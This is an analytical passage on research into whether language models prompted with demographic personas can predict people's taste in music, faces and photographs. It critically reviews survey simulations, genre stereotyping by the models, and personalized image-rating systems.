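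Playing music to people avoids that problem. *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* found that 22,252 people's reactions to unfamiliar excerpts helped predict their openness and extraversion, even after accounting for demographics. A sample that large can reveal very weak relationships, so this result doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. *Associations between musical preferences and personality in female secondary school students* studied 312 pupils at a British girls' school, whose ratings of musical excerpts explained 6.4 percent of the differences in extraversion, 5.6 percent in agreeableness and 4.1 percent in conscientiousness.

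These two studies predicted personality from music, but a simulation usually has to predict a person's response to music, often to a particular song, from a description of that person. If personality explains a few percent of the differences in how much people like jazz, it probably explains even less of the differences in how much they like one jazz recording.

### Predicting taste from background

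Hönekopp's second experiment suggests that knowing a person's racial group adds little to predictions of which faces they like. The faces and raters were Asian, Black and Caucasian in about equal numbers, and people tended to prefer faces from their own group. This preference was statistically significant but small, with average ratings of 3.5 for the rater's own group and 3.3 for the others. By a rough calculation from these averages, it explains only about 1 percent of the lasting differences in which faces people liked. In the third experiment, dividing the raters and faces by sex also made little difference to the beholder index.

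Neither result tests Bourdieu's argument, which was about education and social class. Family background may matter more for art than for faces. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a study of twins, found that their shared environment influenced how closely their taste in abstract images followed the average. We would expect this if people learn at home how to look at art. But knowing that someone has unusual taste isn't enough to predict which pictures they will like.

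Germine and colleagues (2015) also studied twins, focusing on their taste in faces. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they estimated that two people's preferences agree about 50 percent, and that most of the differences come from experiences unique to each person. Even identical twins disagreed. If this is right, a persona could describe someone's parents, schooling and home town in detail and still leave out most of what makes their taste in faces differ from other people's.

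Pugach and colleagues raise the possibility that twins disagree partly because preferences change so easily. Some of what looks like the effect of unique experience would then be noise. The retest figures suggest that this explains only part of the disagreement, because people's private taste in faces was fairly consistent over a week.

### When people can see what others chose

People in all of these experiments judged works without seeing anyone else's opinion, whereas in ordinary life they see bestseller lists and hear what their friends like. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much such influence matters by creating a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

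Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started from zero. The songs and the kinds of people were the same in every world, so any difference in which songs succeeded had to come from chance and people's influence on one another.

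When participants could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also became harder to predict which songs would succeed, since different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects grew when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that were best by the choices of participants who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

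A simulation could correctly predict how every reader would respond to a story in private and still be wrong about how well it sells. To predict sales, it would also need to predict who hears about the story from whom, and small accidents early on might decide the result. Sales figures are also a flawed test of simulated taste, because they reflect what people saw others buying as well as what they enjoyed.

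The experiment doesn't show that seeing the counts changed people's lasting taste. Participants may have used the counts only to decide which songs to try first. Pugach and colleagues cite an experiment by Park, Shimojo and Shimojo (2010), who changed people's preferences by exposing them to certain faces and landscapes. After a week, the changes had disappeared. An outside influence can therefore change what a person chooses that day without changing their lasting taste. A model needs information about such influences to predict the choice, but a persona describes only the person.

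### Where taste differs from opinion

The stable share of people's deviations was 0.65 to 0.71 for pictures, no lower than for survey items. This evidence covers only a few weeks and mostly pictures, but it doesn't support the idea that taste is too changeable for a simulation to predict.

Low agreement doesn't clearly distinguish taste from opinion either. If two raters' judgments correlate at r, one rater's judgments correlate at about √r with a large group's average. This gives 0.63 for the faces in Hönekopp's first experiment and 0.45 for abstract paintings. In the Megastudy, a participant's answers had an average correlation of 0.415 with other participants' average answers, which is close to the figure for paintings. The comparison is loose because the Megastudy's questions covered many subjects and scales. Still, people also disagree a great deal about opinions, and models often predict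 average opinions well.

Survey attitudes and taste differ most clearly in how well recorded facts about people predict them. Suchecki and Florès report that the facts in a persona accounted for 19 percent of the variation in attitudes in the European Social Survey. The link between personality and liking for a musical style was close to zero on average, and a few percent in more favorable studies. These studies measured different facts about people, and education or social class might predict taste better than personality does. But the results for faces and music don't suggest any link as strong as the one between party and vote.

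Taste is still connected to other facts about a person, since the Netflix contest showed that people's ratings of some films help predict their ratings of others. But records made for opinion surveys usually contain many political opinions and few responses to works of art. A test of whether a model can simulate a reader's taste should therefore give the model the reader's ratings of thirty earlier stories as well as their age, income and party.

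## A survey of musical taste answered by language models

The most direct test of whether persona prompts work for taste is to repeat Argyle and colleagues' voter-survey study, using a survey about taste instead. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for music.

The researchers hoped to get around a limit of ordinary surveys. Sociologists can easily ask people whether they like hip-hop, but few people would answer questions about hundreds of rappers. Simulated respondents don't get tired, so if they were accurate, sociologists could study taste at the level of single artists, works or performances. Market research companies have begun to offer panels of simulated respondents, which makes it more urgent to know how accurate they are.

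### The survey and its simulated respondents

The Survey of Public Participation in the Arts has asked Americans about their cultural activities and preferences since 1982. Its 2012 wave covered 37,266 adults, according to the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts agency. Ma and colleagues used data from 9,249 of them, each of whom had answered yes or no to the question "Do you like to listen to…?" for 17 genres, including opera, bluegrass and hip-hop.

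For each respondent, the researchers wrote a persona from seven facts: age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, household income, and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. The prompt began with "It is 2012", gave these facts in a few short sentences, and then listed the 17 genres. It included nothing about the person's politics, religion, habits, or the music they had heard.

GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each persona, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each. That makes 60 simulated respondents for each real one, or 554,940 altogether. The repeated answers give a precise estimate of how each model answers for a persona, but every comparison still depends on the same 9,249 real respondents.

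Ma and colleagues also drew 30 random samples from the human respondents to see how much the results would vary by chance. The links between genres in these samples were practically identical to those in the full survey, so chance can't explain the large differences between the human and simulated links.

### Eight genres instead of four

Real respondents liked 24.18 percent of the genres on average, or about four of the 17. Respondents simulated by Claude liked about seven, and those simulated by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek liked about eight. These averages were higher than the real one by 15.6 percentage points for Claude, 21.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage who liked each of ten genres.

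| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| Pop | 37 | 50 | 46 | 49 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 32 | 57 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 76 | 89 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 45 | 61 |
| Latin | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| All 17 genres | 24 | 46 | 40 | 46 |

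The largest error was for folk music, whose popularity GPT-4.1 overestimated by 63.6 points. Sociologists call people who like a wide range of genres omnivores, and Ma and colleagues describe the simulated respondents as super-omnivorous.

For seven of the 17 genres, including hip-hop, electronic music and opera, all three models' estimates were within ten points of the human figure. All three models underestimated liking for Latin music, reggae, and a category that combined Asian, African and Middle-Eastern music. The overestimation came from the other ten genres, most of which are older American styles or classical music.

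The models also ranked the genres fairly well, correctly showing that classic rock has more fans than opera, for example. Across the 17 genres, the models' published percentages correlate with the human figures at 0.73 for GPT-4.1, 0.76 for DeepSeek and 0.84 for Claude. This is about the same as the 0.774 that Ahn and colleagues found for the Megastudy's average answers, although 17 genres are too few for a precise estimate.

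The models badly misjudged how many fans each genre has. On average, GPT-4.1 was off by 24.8 percentage points, DeepSeek by 23.5 and Claude by 17.9. Guessing 50 percent for every genre, which requires no knowledge of music, would have been off by 26.0 points, so GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did only slightly better than that.

Errors this large also limit how accurate the simulation can be about individuals. If 19 percent of people like folk and 82 percent of the simulated respondents do, at least 63 percent of the simulated answers must be wrong, however they are assigned to people. Averaged over all the genres, GPT-4.1 could have matched at most 75.2 percent of people's answers. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question, which is "yes" for classic rock and "no" for every other genre, would have matched 76.0 percent. Even with the wrong average, GPT-4.1 might still have captured something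 about which people are more likely to like folk.

### Whose taste was hardest to simulate

To compare each person with their simulated counterparts, Ma and colleagues used the Jaccard distance. It treats a person's taste as the set of genres they like:

distance = 1 − (genres that both like) / (genres that at least one of them likes)

Suppose a woman likes country, classic rock and gospel, and her simulated counterpart likes those three along with blues, folk and bluegrass. They share three of the six genres that either of them likes, so the distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The distance ranges from 0, when the two sets of genres are identical, to 1, when they have none in common.

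The measure ignores genres that neither the person nor the simulation marks as liked. In this example, the two answers agree on 14 of the 17 genres, but 11 of those agreements are shared dislikes and don't count. This makes sense when most people dislike most genres, since otherwise two people with no favorites in common could look very similar. Ignoring shared dislikes also means a simulation that marks too many genres as liked gets a high distance, even when it includes all of the person's real favorites.

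Ma and colleagues expected a "minority penalty", with models worst at simulating people who are less represented in the training text, such as racial minorities and people with less money or education. They found mostly the reverse. The distance was larger for richer people, 0.02 larger for white respondents than for others, and rose by 0.01 with each additional year of schooling. Only gender fitted the expectation, with a distance 0.03 larger for women. These differences are all small, and the traits in the analysis together explained only 6 percent of the variation in distance.

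This doesn't show that the models understood poorer people's taste better, because the income results below suggest that they tended to give richer personas an extra liking for classical music, jazz and Broadway musicals, and every unwarranted "yes" increases the distance. White respondents were easier to simulate than others, by 0.06, for genres that had appeared in the US singles chart in the preceding seven years, but harder, by 0.09, for the remaining genres.

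Studies of opinions have found more signs that models simulate some groups less accurately. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Adding a persona changed little for most questions, but it disproportionately distorted results for a few questions and for underrepresented groups. Lam and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues (2026), working in Singapore, found simulated opinions more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The groups that are hardest to simulate may therefore depend on the subject.

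Ma and colleagues don't report the average distance for everyone, or the distance between two real people with the same seven traits. The second figure would have been especially useful. If two 45-year-old white women with the same education and income typically have very different tastes, we can't expect a model given only those facts to match either of them.

### Which genres go together

A good simulation should also reproduce which tastes go together. For example, someone who likes blues is more likely than other people to like jazz. Ma and colleagues measured the link between each pair of genres with Cramér's V, which Argyle and colleagues had used for political answers. Here is an invented example with 100 people.

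| | Like classic rock | Don't like classic rock |
|---|---|---|
| Like blues | 30 | 10 |
| Don't like blues | 20 | 40 |

Forty people like blues and 50 like classic rock. If the two were unrelated, we would expect half of the blues fans, or 20 people, to like classic rock as well. The same reasoning gives expected numbers of 20, 30 and 30 for the other three cells. Each real number differs from the expected one by 10. We square each difference, divide it by the expected number, and add up the results:

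χ² = 100/20 + 100/20 + 100/30 + 100/30 = 16.7

For two yes-or-no questions, V is the square root of χ² divided by the number of people:

V = √(16.7 / 100) = 0.41

This is close to the real link between blues and classic rock in the survey, which was 0.40.

Across the 136 possible pairs of the 17 genres, the average V was 0.247 for the simulated respondents and 0.264 for the real ones, so on average the simulated tastes were about as connected as human tastes. But the strongly linked pairs were different in the two groups, and the simulated and human values had a correlation of only 0.06 across the pairs.

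| Pair of genres | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Bluegrass and folk | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Blues and jazz | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Electronic and gospel | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Over-liking explains some of the missing links, because liking a genre that almost everybody likes is weak evidence of a person's other tastes. About 97 percent of the simulated respondents liked classic rock and 74 percent liked blues. At those percentages, V couldn't have exceeded 0.32 even if every simulated blues fan had also liked classic rock.

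The correlation of 0.06 may exaggerate the failure, though, because V doesn't show whether fans of one genre tend to like or dislike another. If the two columns in the example were swapped, so that only 10 of the 40 blues fans liked classic rock and 40 of the other 60 people did, V would still be 0.41, even though blues fans would tend to dislike classic rock.

The surprisingly strong link between hip-hop and bluegrass is probably of this kind. As the next results show, the models made white personas like bluegrass much more and hip-hop much less, so few simulated respondents would have liked both. Similarly, simulated liking for electronic music fell with age while liking for gospel rose. Among people, both pairs are very weakly linked. If the models gave each pair opposing audiences, their answers reflected which genres are furthest apart but greatly exaggerated the separation. A measure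 that distinguished positive from negative links might therefore have shown considerably more agreement.

### Age, income, gender and race

Ma and colleagues next estimated how each trait was related to liking each genre, holding the other recorded traits constant. The table shows some of the results for gender and race, in percentage points. The first row means that women were 10.7 points more likely than otherwise similar men to like Broadway musicals.

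| Difference | Genre | People | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Broadway | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| | Pop | +8.3 | +41.1 |
| | Country | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| White people compared with others | Bluegrass | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| | Hip-hop | −11.0 | −43.0 |
| | Reggae | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| | Pop | +7.5 | −16.5 |

Many of the simulated differences were in the right direction but several times too large. A promoter who used the simulation to choose an audience for a Broadway show, for example, would have picked the right sex but greatly overestimated the difference between men and women. Real preferences that don't fit a stereotype, such as women's greater liking for country music, tended to shrink or disappear in the simulation. The models also reversed the racial difference in liking for pop music.

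The models also skewed liking for some genres too far toward younger people. In the human data, liking for alternative rock fell only slightly with age, but the simulated decline was about twenty times as steep. Liking for classic rock rose strongly with age among humans, and the models reproduced less than half of that increase. They got the relationship with age about right for country and bluegrass.

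For income, by contrast, the models often added a link that the human data lack. Simulated respondents with higher incomes were significantly more likely to enjoy classical music, jazz or opera than otherwise similar ones with lower incomes, but real people were not. If Ma and colleagues used natural logarithms of income, as is usual, doubling a persona's income raised its chance of liking classical music by about 7 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for real people. For 11 of the 17 genres, liking rose more with income among simulated respondents than among real people.

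Ma and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced a mid-twentieth-century hierarchy of taste, much like the one Bourdieu described, which Americans have since largely abandoned. Their evidence supports this for income. But class also includes education, which Bourdieu thought mattered most, and their analysis holds education constant when measuring the effect of income. Real classical music fans may still be unusually well educated. Ma and colleagues don't compare the effects of education in the human and simulated answers, so the models' picture of class might be more accurate than the income results suggest.

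### Whether simulated opinions have the same faults

Simulated opinions share these faults in several respects, and to that extent the faults aren't evidence against extending the opinion survey results to taste.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They compared each model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. Ma and colleagues did not make this comparison.

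On the American questions, the lookup table predicted 58.9 percent of people's answers, and the best model only matched it, even though the personas included each person's party and political views. On the international questions, when the models had to give a single answer, they were 14 to 22 points less accurate than the table. If models can't beat a lookup table at simulating opinions, poor results with demographic personas aren't good evidence of a problem specific to music.

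Stereotyping was just as severe for opinions. Political views explained about 10 percent of the differences in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for the models. Chen and colleagues also considered a company that uses the simulations to find the group that holds an attitude most strongly. The simulations exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and gave the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

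Suchecki and Florès's results may help explain why the music personas produced such strong stereotypes. In their European data, the persona fact closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. When they removed that fact, the next most important one usually took its place. A music persona has only seven facts, so the model may base its answer to a question about hip-hop mostly on race and age, and its answer to one about opera mostly on income.

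Simulated opinions also correlate with one another in the wrong ways. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with Americans' answers and found that the simulated attitudes were much more tightly connected than the real ones. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Williams and colleagues found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning could reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey. In the music survey, unlike in Barrie and Cerina's study, the average link between genres was about as strong in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

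The best direct comparison is Lam and colleagues' simulation of Singaporeans, since Xiangyu Ma worked on both studies and they used similar methods. The links between opinions in the simulated data correlated with those in the human data at 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethical questions. These correlations are clearly better than the 0.06 for music, though they also rely on Cramér's V and so have the same limitation. The simulation did much worse on the spread of answers, which averaged less than a quarter of the human spread.

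The simulated averages were also somewhat more accurate for opinions than for music. Lam and colleagues found a typical error of 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations. In the same unit, the music errors were 0.41 for Claude, 0.54 for DeepSeek and 0.57 for GPT-4.1. But for opinions on immigration alone, the error was 0.47 to 0.60, about the same as for music. The comparison also gives opinions an advantage, because Lam and colleagues used a much newer model and personas with 14 facts instead of seven.

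Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared simulated answers with those of 2,000 Americans and reported failures on both political and non-political questions. The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the academic studies support it.

Simulated musical taste therefore looks worse than simulated opinion in some ways, but most of its faults also appear in simulated opinion surveys. The exception may be how many things simulated respondents say they like.

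### Why they like so much

Ma and colleagues suggest that the over-liking comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This training may reward agreeable answers and so make a model say yes too often.

The genre results don't fit a general habit of saying yes, since the models underestimated how many people like reggae and Latin music. Lam and colleagues' results don't fit it either. Their simulated Singaporeans agreed too often that immigration fills important jobs, but when the researchers split the survey across several prompts, the same simulated respondents disagreed too often that immigration increases crime. This looks more like a favorable attitude to immigration than a habit of agreeing. A favorable attitude to well-regarded music might similarly explain the results for jazz, folk and gospel, but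 it wouldn't explain why the models didn't overestimate opera. Asking which genres a persona dislikes would help separate the two explanations, because a model that tends to agree should report too many dislikes.

They also suggest that a model can learn common claims about genres from its training text without learning which combinations of music people actually like. People often write that opera is for the elite or that hip-hop is for the young, but they rarely list everything they enjoy. Ma and colleagues think this may be why models simulate political opinions better than cultural preferences, and they expect accuracy to fall as topics shift from things people discuss explicitly to things they mainly do or feel.

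The stereotypes and the income results fit this explanation well. But the explanation predicts a difference of degree between opinions and taste, which the study can't measure because it included no political questions. A better test would be to ask the same models, with the same personas, about both politics and music.

### How much the music study can tell us

The best-known successes at simulating votes used personas that included the person's party and ideology. The equivalent for music would be a persona that mentions a few favorite artists. GPT-3's election results and Ma and colleagues' music results therefore differ in both the subject and the relevance of the persona, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Ma and colleagues show that seven demographic facts are a poor basis for simulating musical taste, but they didn't test richer personas.

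*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) reports a study at the streaming company Deezer in which three models described 64 people's taste from their listening histories, and the participants rated how well each description matched them. The models had much more relevant information to work from, but it is easier to write a description that someone accepts than to predict their response to a new song. The participants also worked for Deezer, so they probably knew more about music than most listeners.

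Ma and colleagues used only one prompt format, and a different one might have reduced the over-liking. When Chen and colleagues asked models for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single answer, the simulated distributions for the American questions came much closer to the human ones. The gap, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, shrank from between 0.056 and 0.090 to between 0.011 and 0.023. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a persona likes folk music might give a probability of only 40 percent if asked for one. Putting all 17 genres in one prompt probably mattered less, since Lam and colleagues found that combining questions did no harm.

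The survey's age is another complication. The models learned from text written largely after 2012, so they may have attributed later tastes to people from that year despite the instruction in the prompt. But they are also more likely to have seen the results of an old survey. The National Endowment for the Arts (2015) published a long report on the 2012 wave, with a section on listening preferences, and sociologists have used the survey for decades. The models' large errors suggest that they either hadn't learned these figures or couldn't use them when answering as a persona.

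The human answers are imperfect too. Household members or other proxies answered for 31.7 percent of the adults in the 2012 wave. If proxies answered any of the music questions, those answers record what they believed about another person's taste, and they may have been wrong. Such errors could weaken real links between tastes and traits, but they could hardly account for a difference of 60 points.

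All three models are well out of date, and there seems to be no replication yet with newer models or another country's music survey. Ma and colleagues expect that better models and methods could change the results, but the evidence from opinion surveys gives this only limited support. In Chen and colleagues' study, larger models stereotyped at least as much as a small one, and Park and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about one percentage point from demographic facts.

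The study also used genre labels, which mean different things to different people. One respondent may take "blues" to mean old recordings from Mississippi, while another thinks of rhythm and blues on the radio. Someone who says they dislike blues, in either sense, might still love a particular blues song. Asking about labels makes the survey resemble an opinion poll and gives the model only the genre's reputation to judge. When Abe and colleagues showed models photographs, the models' ratings came close to people's average beauty ratings without personas. Simulations might therefore do better with particular works than they did with genre names, at least for the average response.

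## Predicting one person's response to particular images and stories

Ratings of particular works test individual taste more directly than answers about genres. Researchers can give a model some of a person's ratings and check how well it predicts the rest. Two recent studies did this, one with photographs and the other with short literary passages. Both also asked people to describe their own taste, so we can compare what a model learns from the description with what it learns from the ratings.

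Computer scientists call the picture version of this problem personalized image aesthetics assessment. Goree, Khoo and Crandall explain in *Correct for Whom?* that most early systems estimated the average rating from a group of observers, while some recent ones adapt to an individual using a few of that person's ratings.

### A system that interviews people about photographs

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) presents a system that uses both ratings and an interview. The same team ran the study of beauty and bodily feeling described earlier. Here they recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, and had each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

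The 300 photographs came from a collection of 31,220 images that 438 people had already rated for *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*. Abe and colleagues picked photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants, with equal numbers of low, middling and high average ratings in each category. They set aside 45 for the final test and used the other 255 to build a separate prediction system for each participant.

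After rating the photographs, participants typed answers to 35 questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One copy of the model asked the questions, and a second copy analyzed each answer, formed hypotheses about the person's taste, and suggested what to explore next. The questions covered the subjects and stories people like in images, physical reactions such as goosebumps, and likes and dislikes unrelated to images.

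The researchers separately trained an image network, a program that predicts a rating from the picture alone. They trained it first on average ratings, then on the participant's own ratings.

Claude then described properties of the photographs that the image network might have missed, such as, to invent an example, a feeling of solitude. A cheaper language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored how well each description fitted each photograph, from 0 to 4. A simple regression used these scores to predict the participant's ratings. Next, Claude looked at the photographs with the largest prediction errors, along with the notes from the interview, and proposed new properties that might explain the errors. The system repeated this for ten rounds and discarded properties that rarely applied or were almost unrelated to the ratings.

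In the last step, a statistical model combined the scores with the image network's prediction. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

### How accurate the predictions were

On the 45 test photographs, the full system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone. Both errors were about one step on the rating scale, and adding the language-model components reduced the error by only about a fortieth of a step. The improvement was statistically significant, and the full system was more accurate for 70 percent of participants.

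This was the best of ten versions Abe and colleagues tested. One other version also beat the image network significantly, seven were significantly worse, and one did not differ significantly from it. Every version that was not given the image network's prediction had an average error of at least 0.607. The photographs were therefore more useful for predicting ratings than verbal descriptions of them.

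The system did best on the 59 test ratings of 5, where its error was on average 21 percent smaller than the image network's. This would be valuable to a studio, which mainly wants to know what people will love. But looking only at photographs that received a 5 favors any method that tends to predict higher ratings, even if it can't tell which photographs will receive them. A better test would count how many of the photographs the system expected a participant to love received a 5.

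Abe and colleagues also compared the system with prompted language models, predictions by fellow participants, the average rating of the other 29 participants, and a retest more than two weeks later. The prompts included 12 of the participant's ratings as examples. Each human predictor predicted the ratings of five others after studying 255 ratings and an interview summary for each person.

The full system had the smallest average error, and the human predictors had the largest. The average of the other participants' ratings was less accurate than most of the automated methods. Both the full system and the image network came closer to the original ratings than the retest did. The table compares each method with the most accurate of the five people who predicted a given participant's ratings.

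| Prediction method | Participants, out of 30, for whom it beat the best human predictor |
|---|---|
| Full system | 22 |
| Image network | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 16 |
| Participant's own retest | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 |
| Average of the other 29 participants | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 |

In each of the three model families, the newer model did no better than the older one. Even the newer ones are now old, so a recent model might do better. The language models were also at a disadvantage because they saw only 12 ratings, while the image network had learned from 255. But more examples might not have helped much. *Assessing the Aesthetic Evaluation Capabilities of GPT-4 with Vision* (2024) found that GPT-4 performed about equally well with every number of example ratings tested, as long as it had at least one. Asking the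 model to first work out the person's tendencies made no difference either.

Part of the system's advantage over the average of other participants may come from detecting how generously each person rates photographs in general, which 255 ratings are more than enough to reveal. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the system predicted anyone's preferences for particular photographs. A fairer baseline would have taken the other participants' average for each photograph and raised or lowered it by the participant's usual difference from the others.

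The photographs also ranged from unpopular to very popular, so distinguishing good pictures from bad ones could be enough to make a fairly accurate prediction. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* shows that judging images with the same subject matter is much harder. The best of 20 advanced models correctly picked both the best and the worst image, regardless of image order, in only 26.5 percent of tasks, compared with 68.9 percent for human experts. The correct answers were the shared judgments of ten experts, so the models often failed even without having to predict an individual's taste.

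### Why people predicted each other badly

Abe and colleagues suggest that people's own taste distorts their predictions of what others like. For each photograph, they subtracted the other person's rating from both the prediction and the predictor's own rating. The two differences were positively correlated, with one exception.

However, both differences subtract the same rating. If the other person gave a photograph an unusually low rating, both differences will tend to be large, even if the predictor never thought about their own taste. If the prediction and the two people's ratings were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation would still be 0.5. People may well assume that others share their taste, but this calculation can't establish it. A better test would be whether predictors with different tastes made different predictions about the same person and photograph.

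When participants saw several sets of predictions about themselves and chose the closest, they also preferred the automated ones to the human ones. But their preferences among the automated methods didn't match the ranking by average error. Abe and colleagues think people may have judged by a few photographs they cared about. A company that chooses a simulation by asking customers how well it matches them could therefore pick a less accurate one.

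### Whether the system knows people better than they know themselves

Most surprisingly, the system predicted people's ratings more accurately than their own later ratings did. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self does. But a system can achieve this even with quite imperfect knowledge of that taste.

As with the film ratings, the difference between two ratings contains noise from both occasions, while a predictor that knew the person's stable taste exactly would miss only by the noise in one. Abe and colleagues report average errors, not root mean squares, so the figures change slightly. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two ratings differ on average by

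√2 · √(2/π) · σ = 1.13σ

and the perfect predictor's average error is

√(2/π) · σ = 0.80σ

Perfect knowledge therefore beats a retest by a wide margin, which leaves room for imperfect knowledge to beat it as well. If the predictor misjudges the person's stable taste by an amount that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, its average error is

0.80 · √(σ² + τ²)

This is below 1.13σ whenever τ is smaller than σ, so a system can beat the retest if its errors about the person's taste are typically smaller than the noise in a single rating. For the same reason, a participant's own earlier answer was far from a perfect predictor in the survey reanalysis.

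We can roughly estimate the system's error about people's stable taste. The image network also had a smaller error than the retest, so the two sets of ratings must have differed by at least about 0.56 points on average. If the difference was only slightly larger, σ was about 0.50, and a predictor that knew each person's stable taste exactly would have been off by about 0.40 points. The system was off by 0.549, which would make τ about 0.48, so its errors about stable taste would be nearly as large as the noise.

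These figures assume the noise follows a bell curve. Someone who can't decide between 3 and 4 might instead pick one at random each time. Two of their ratings would match half the time and differ by one point otherwise, so the average difference would be half a point. A perfect predictor would predict 3.5 and also be wrong by half a point every time, so it would have no advantage over a retest. Real noise is probably somewhere between these two cases.

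The design of the experiment also favored the system, which learned from ratings that the participant gave in the same session as the test ratings. It could therefore pick up how generous the person was feeling at the time. The retest came at least two weeks later. By then the participants had been interviewed, and most agreed strongly that the experiment had given them a clearer understanding of their taste. They also began the second session by predicting five other people's ratings of the test photographs, and apparently took the retest afterwards. Thinking about how others see a picture may have changed their own opinion of it.

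A stricter comparison would use the average of each person's ratings of the photographs on several later occasions. By the same calculation, the average of four later ratings would be off by 0.89σ, much closer to the 0.80σ of a perfect predictor. A system that beat this average would predict the person's taste well.

### What the interview added

To find out whether the interview helped, Abe and colleagues repeated the analysis without it. The table shows the average error for four of the ten versions.

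| Version | With interview | Without interview |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, with the image network | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Random forest, with the image network | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Random forest, without the image network | 0.607 | 0.598 |
| Linear regression, without the image network | 0.669 | 0.615 |

The interview reduced the error of the best version by 0.003 points. In eight of the ten versions, the error was smaller without it.

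Abe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interview "plays a crucial role", because two versions that included it significantly beat the image network and no version without it did. But a difference of 0.003 points can be enough to make a result statistically significant. They compared each version with the image network, not with the same version without the interview, so they haven't shown that the interview improved the predictions.

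The interview may have been less useful because Claude used it only to propose properties of photographs, and Claude could also propose useful ones by looking at the photographs the person had rated. The interview might also have drawn attention to things people enjoy talking about but that hardly affect their ratings, which would explain why it made some versions of the system worse. An interview might help more when there are only ten ratings to learn from, but Abe and colleagues didn't test that.

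Participants gave an average of 5.5 out of 7 when asked whether the AI had understood their aesthetic preferences well. A person's sense that an AI understands their taste is therefore poor evidence that it can predict their responses accurately.

### Profiles for people with no ratings

An interview or profile would be most useful when someone hasn't rated anything yet. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this case in *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*. They leave an existing language model unchanged and add components that control how it takes in information from the picture, so the profile can influence which parts of the picture affect the rating. To show that the profile captures individual taste, such a method has to outperform the same model without a profile, not just do well overall.

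One study gives some reason to doubt that demographic profiles would pass this test. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that can process images and found that telling them about the person's identity often made their judgments more biased, especially judgments about emotions. Larger models stereotyped less and agreed better with human preferences.

Other researchers start from pictures a person likes. *PreferThinker* describes a model that looks at a person's reference images, writes a profile of their preferences, and uses the profile to judge new images. The profile may include preferences that the person wouldn't have mentioned in an interview, but it still misses any that the model can't put into words.

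In *What Do Vision–Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka examined the numbers that models compute internally when processing a picture and found that they contain information about many aesthetic attributes. They then used these numbers to adapt predictions to individuals without retraining the model. A model may therefore have relevant information about a picture that it doesn't use when simply asked to predict a rating.

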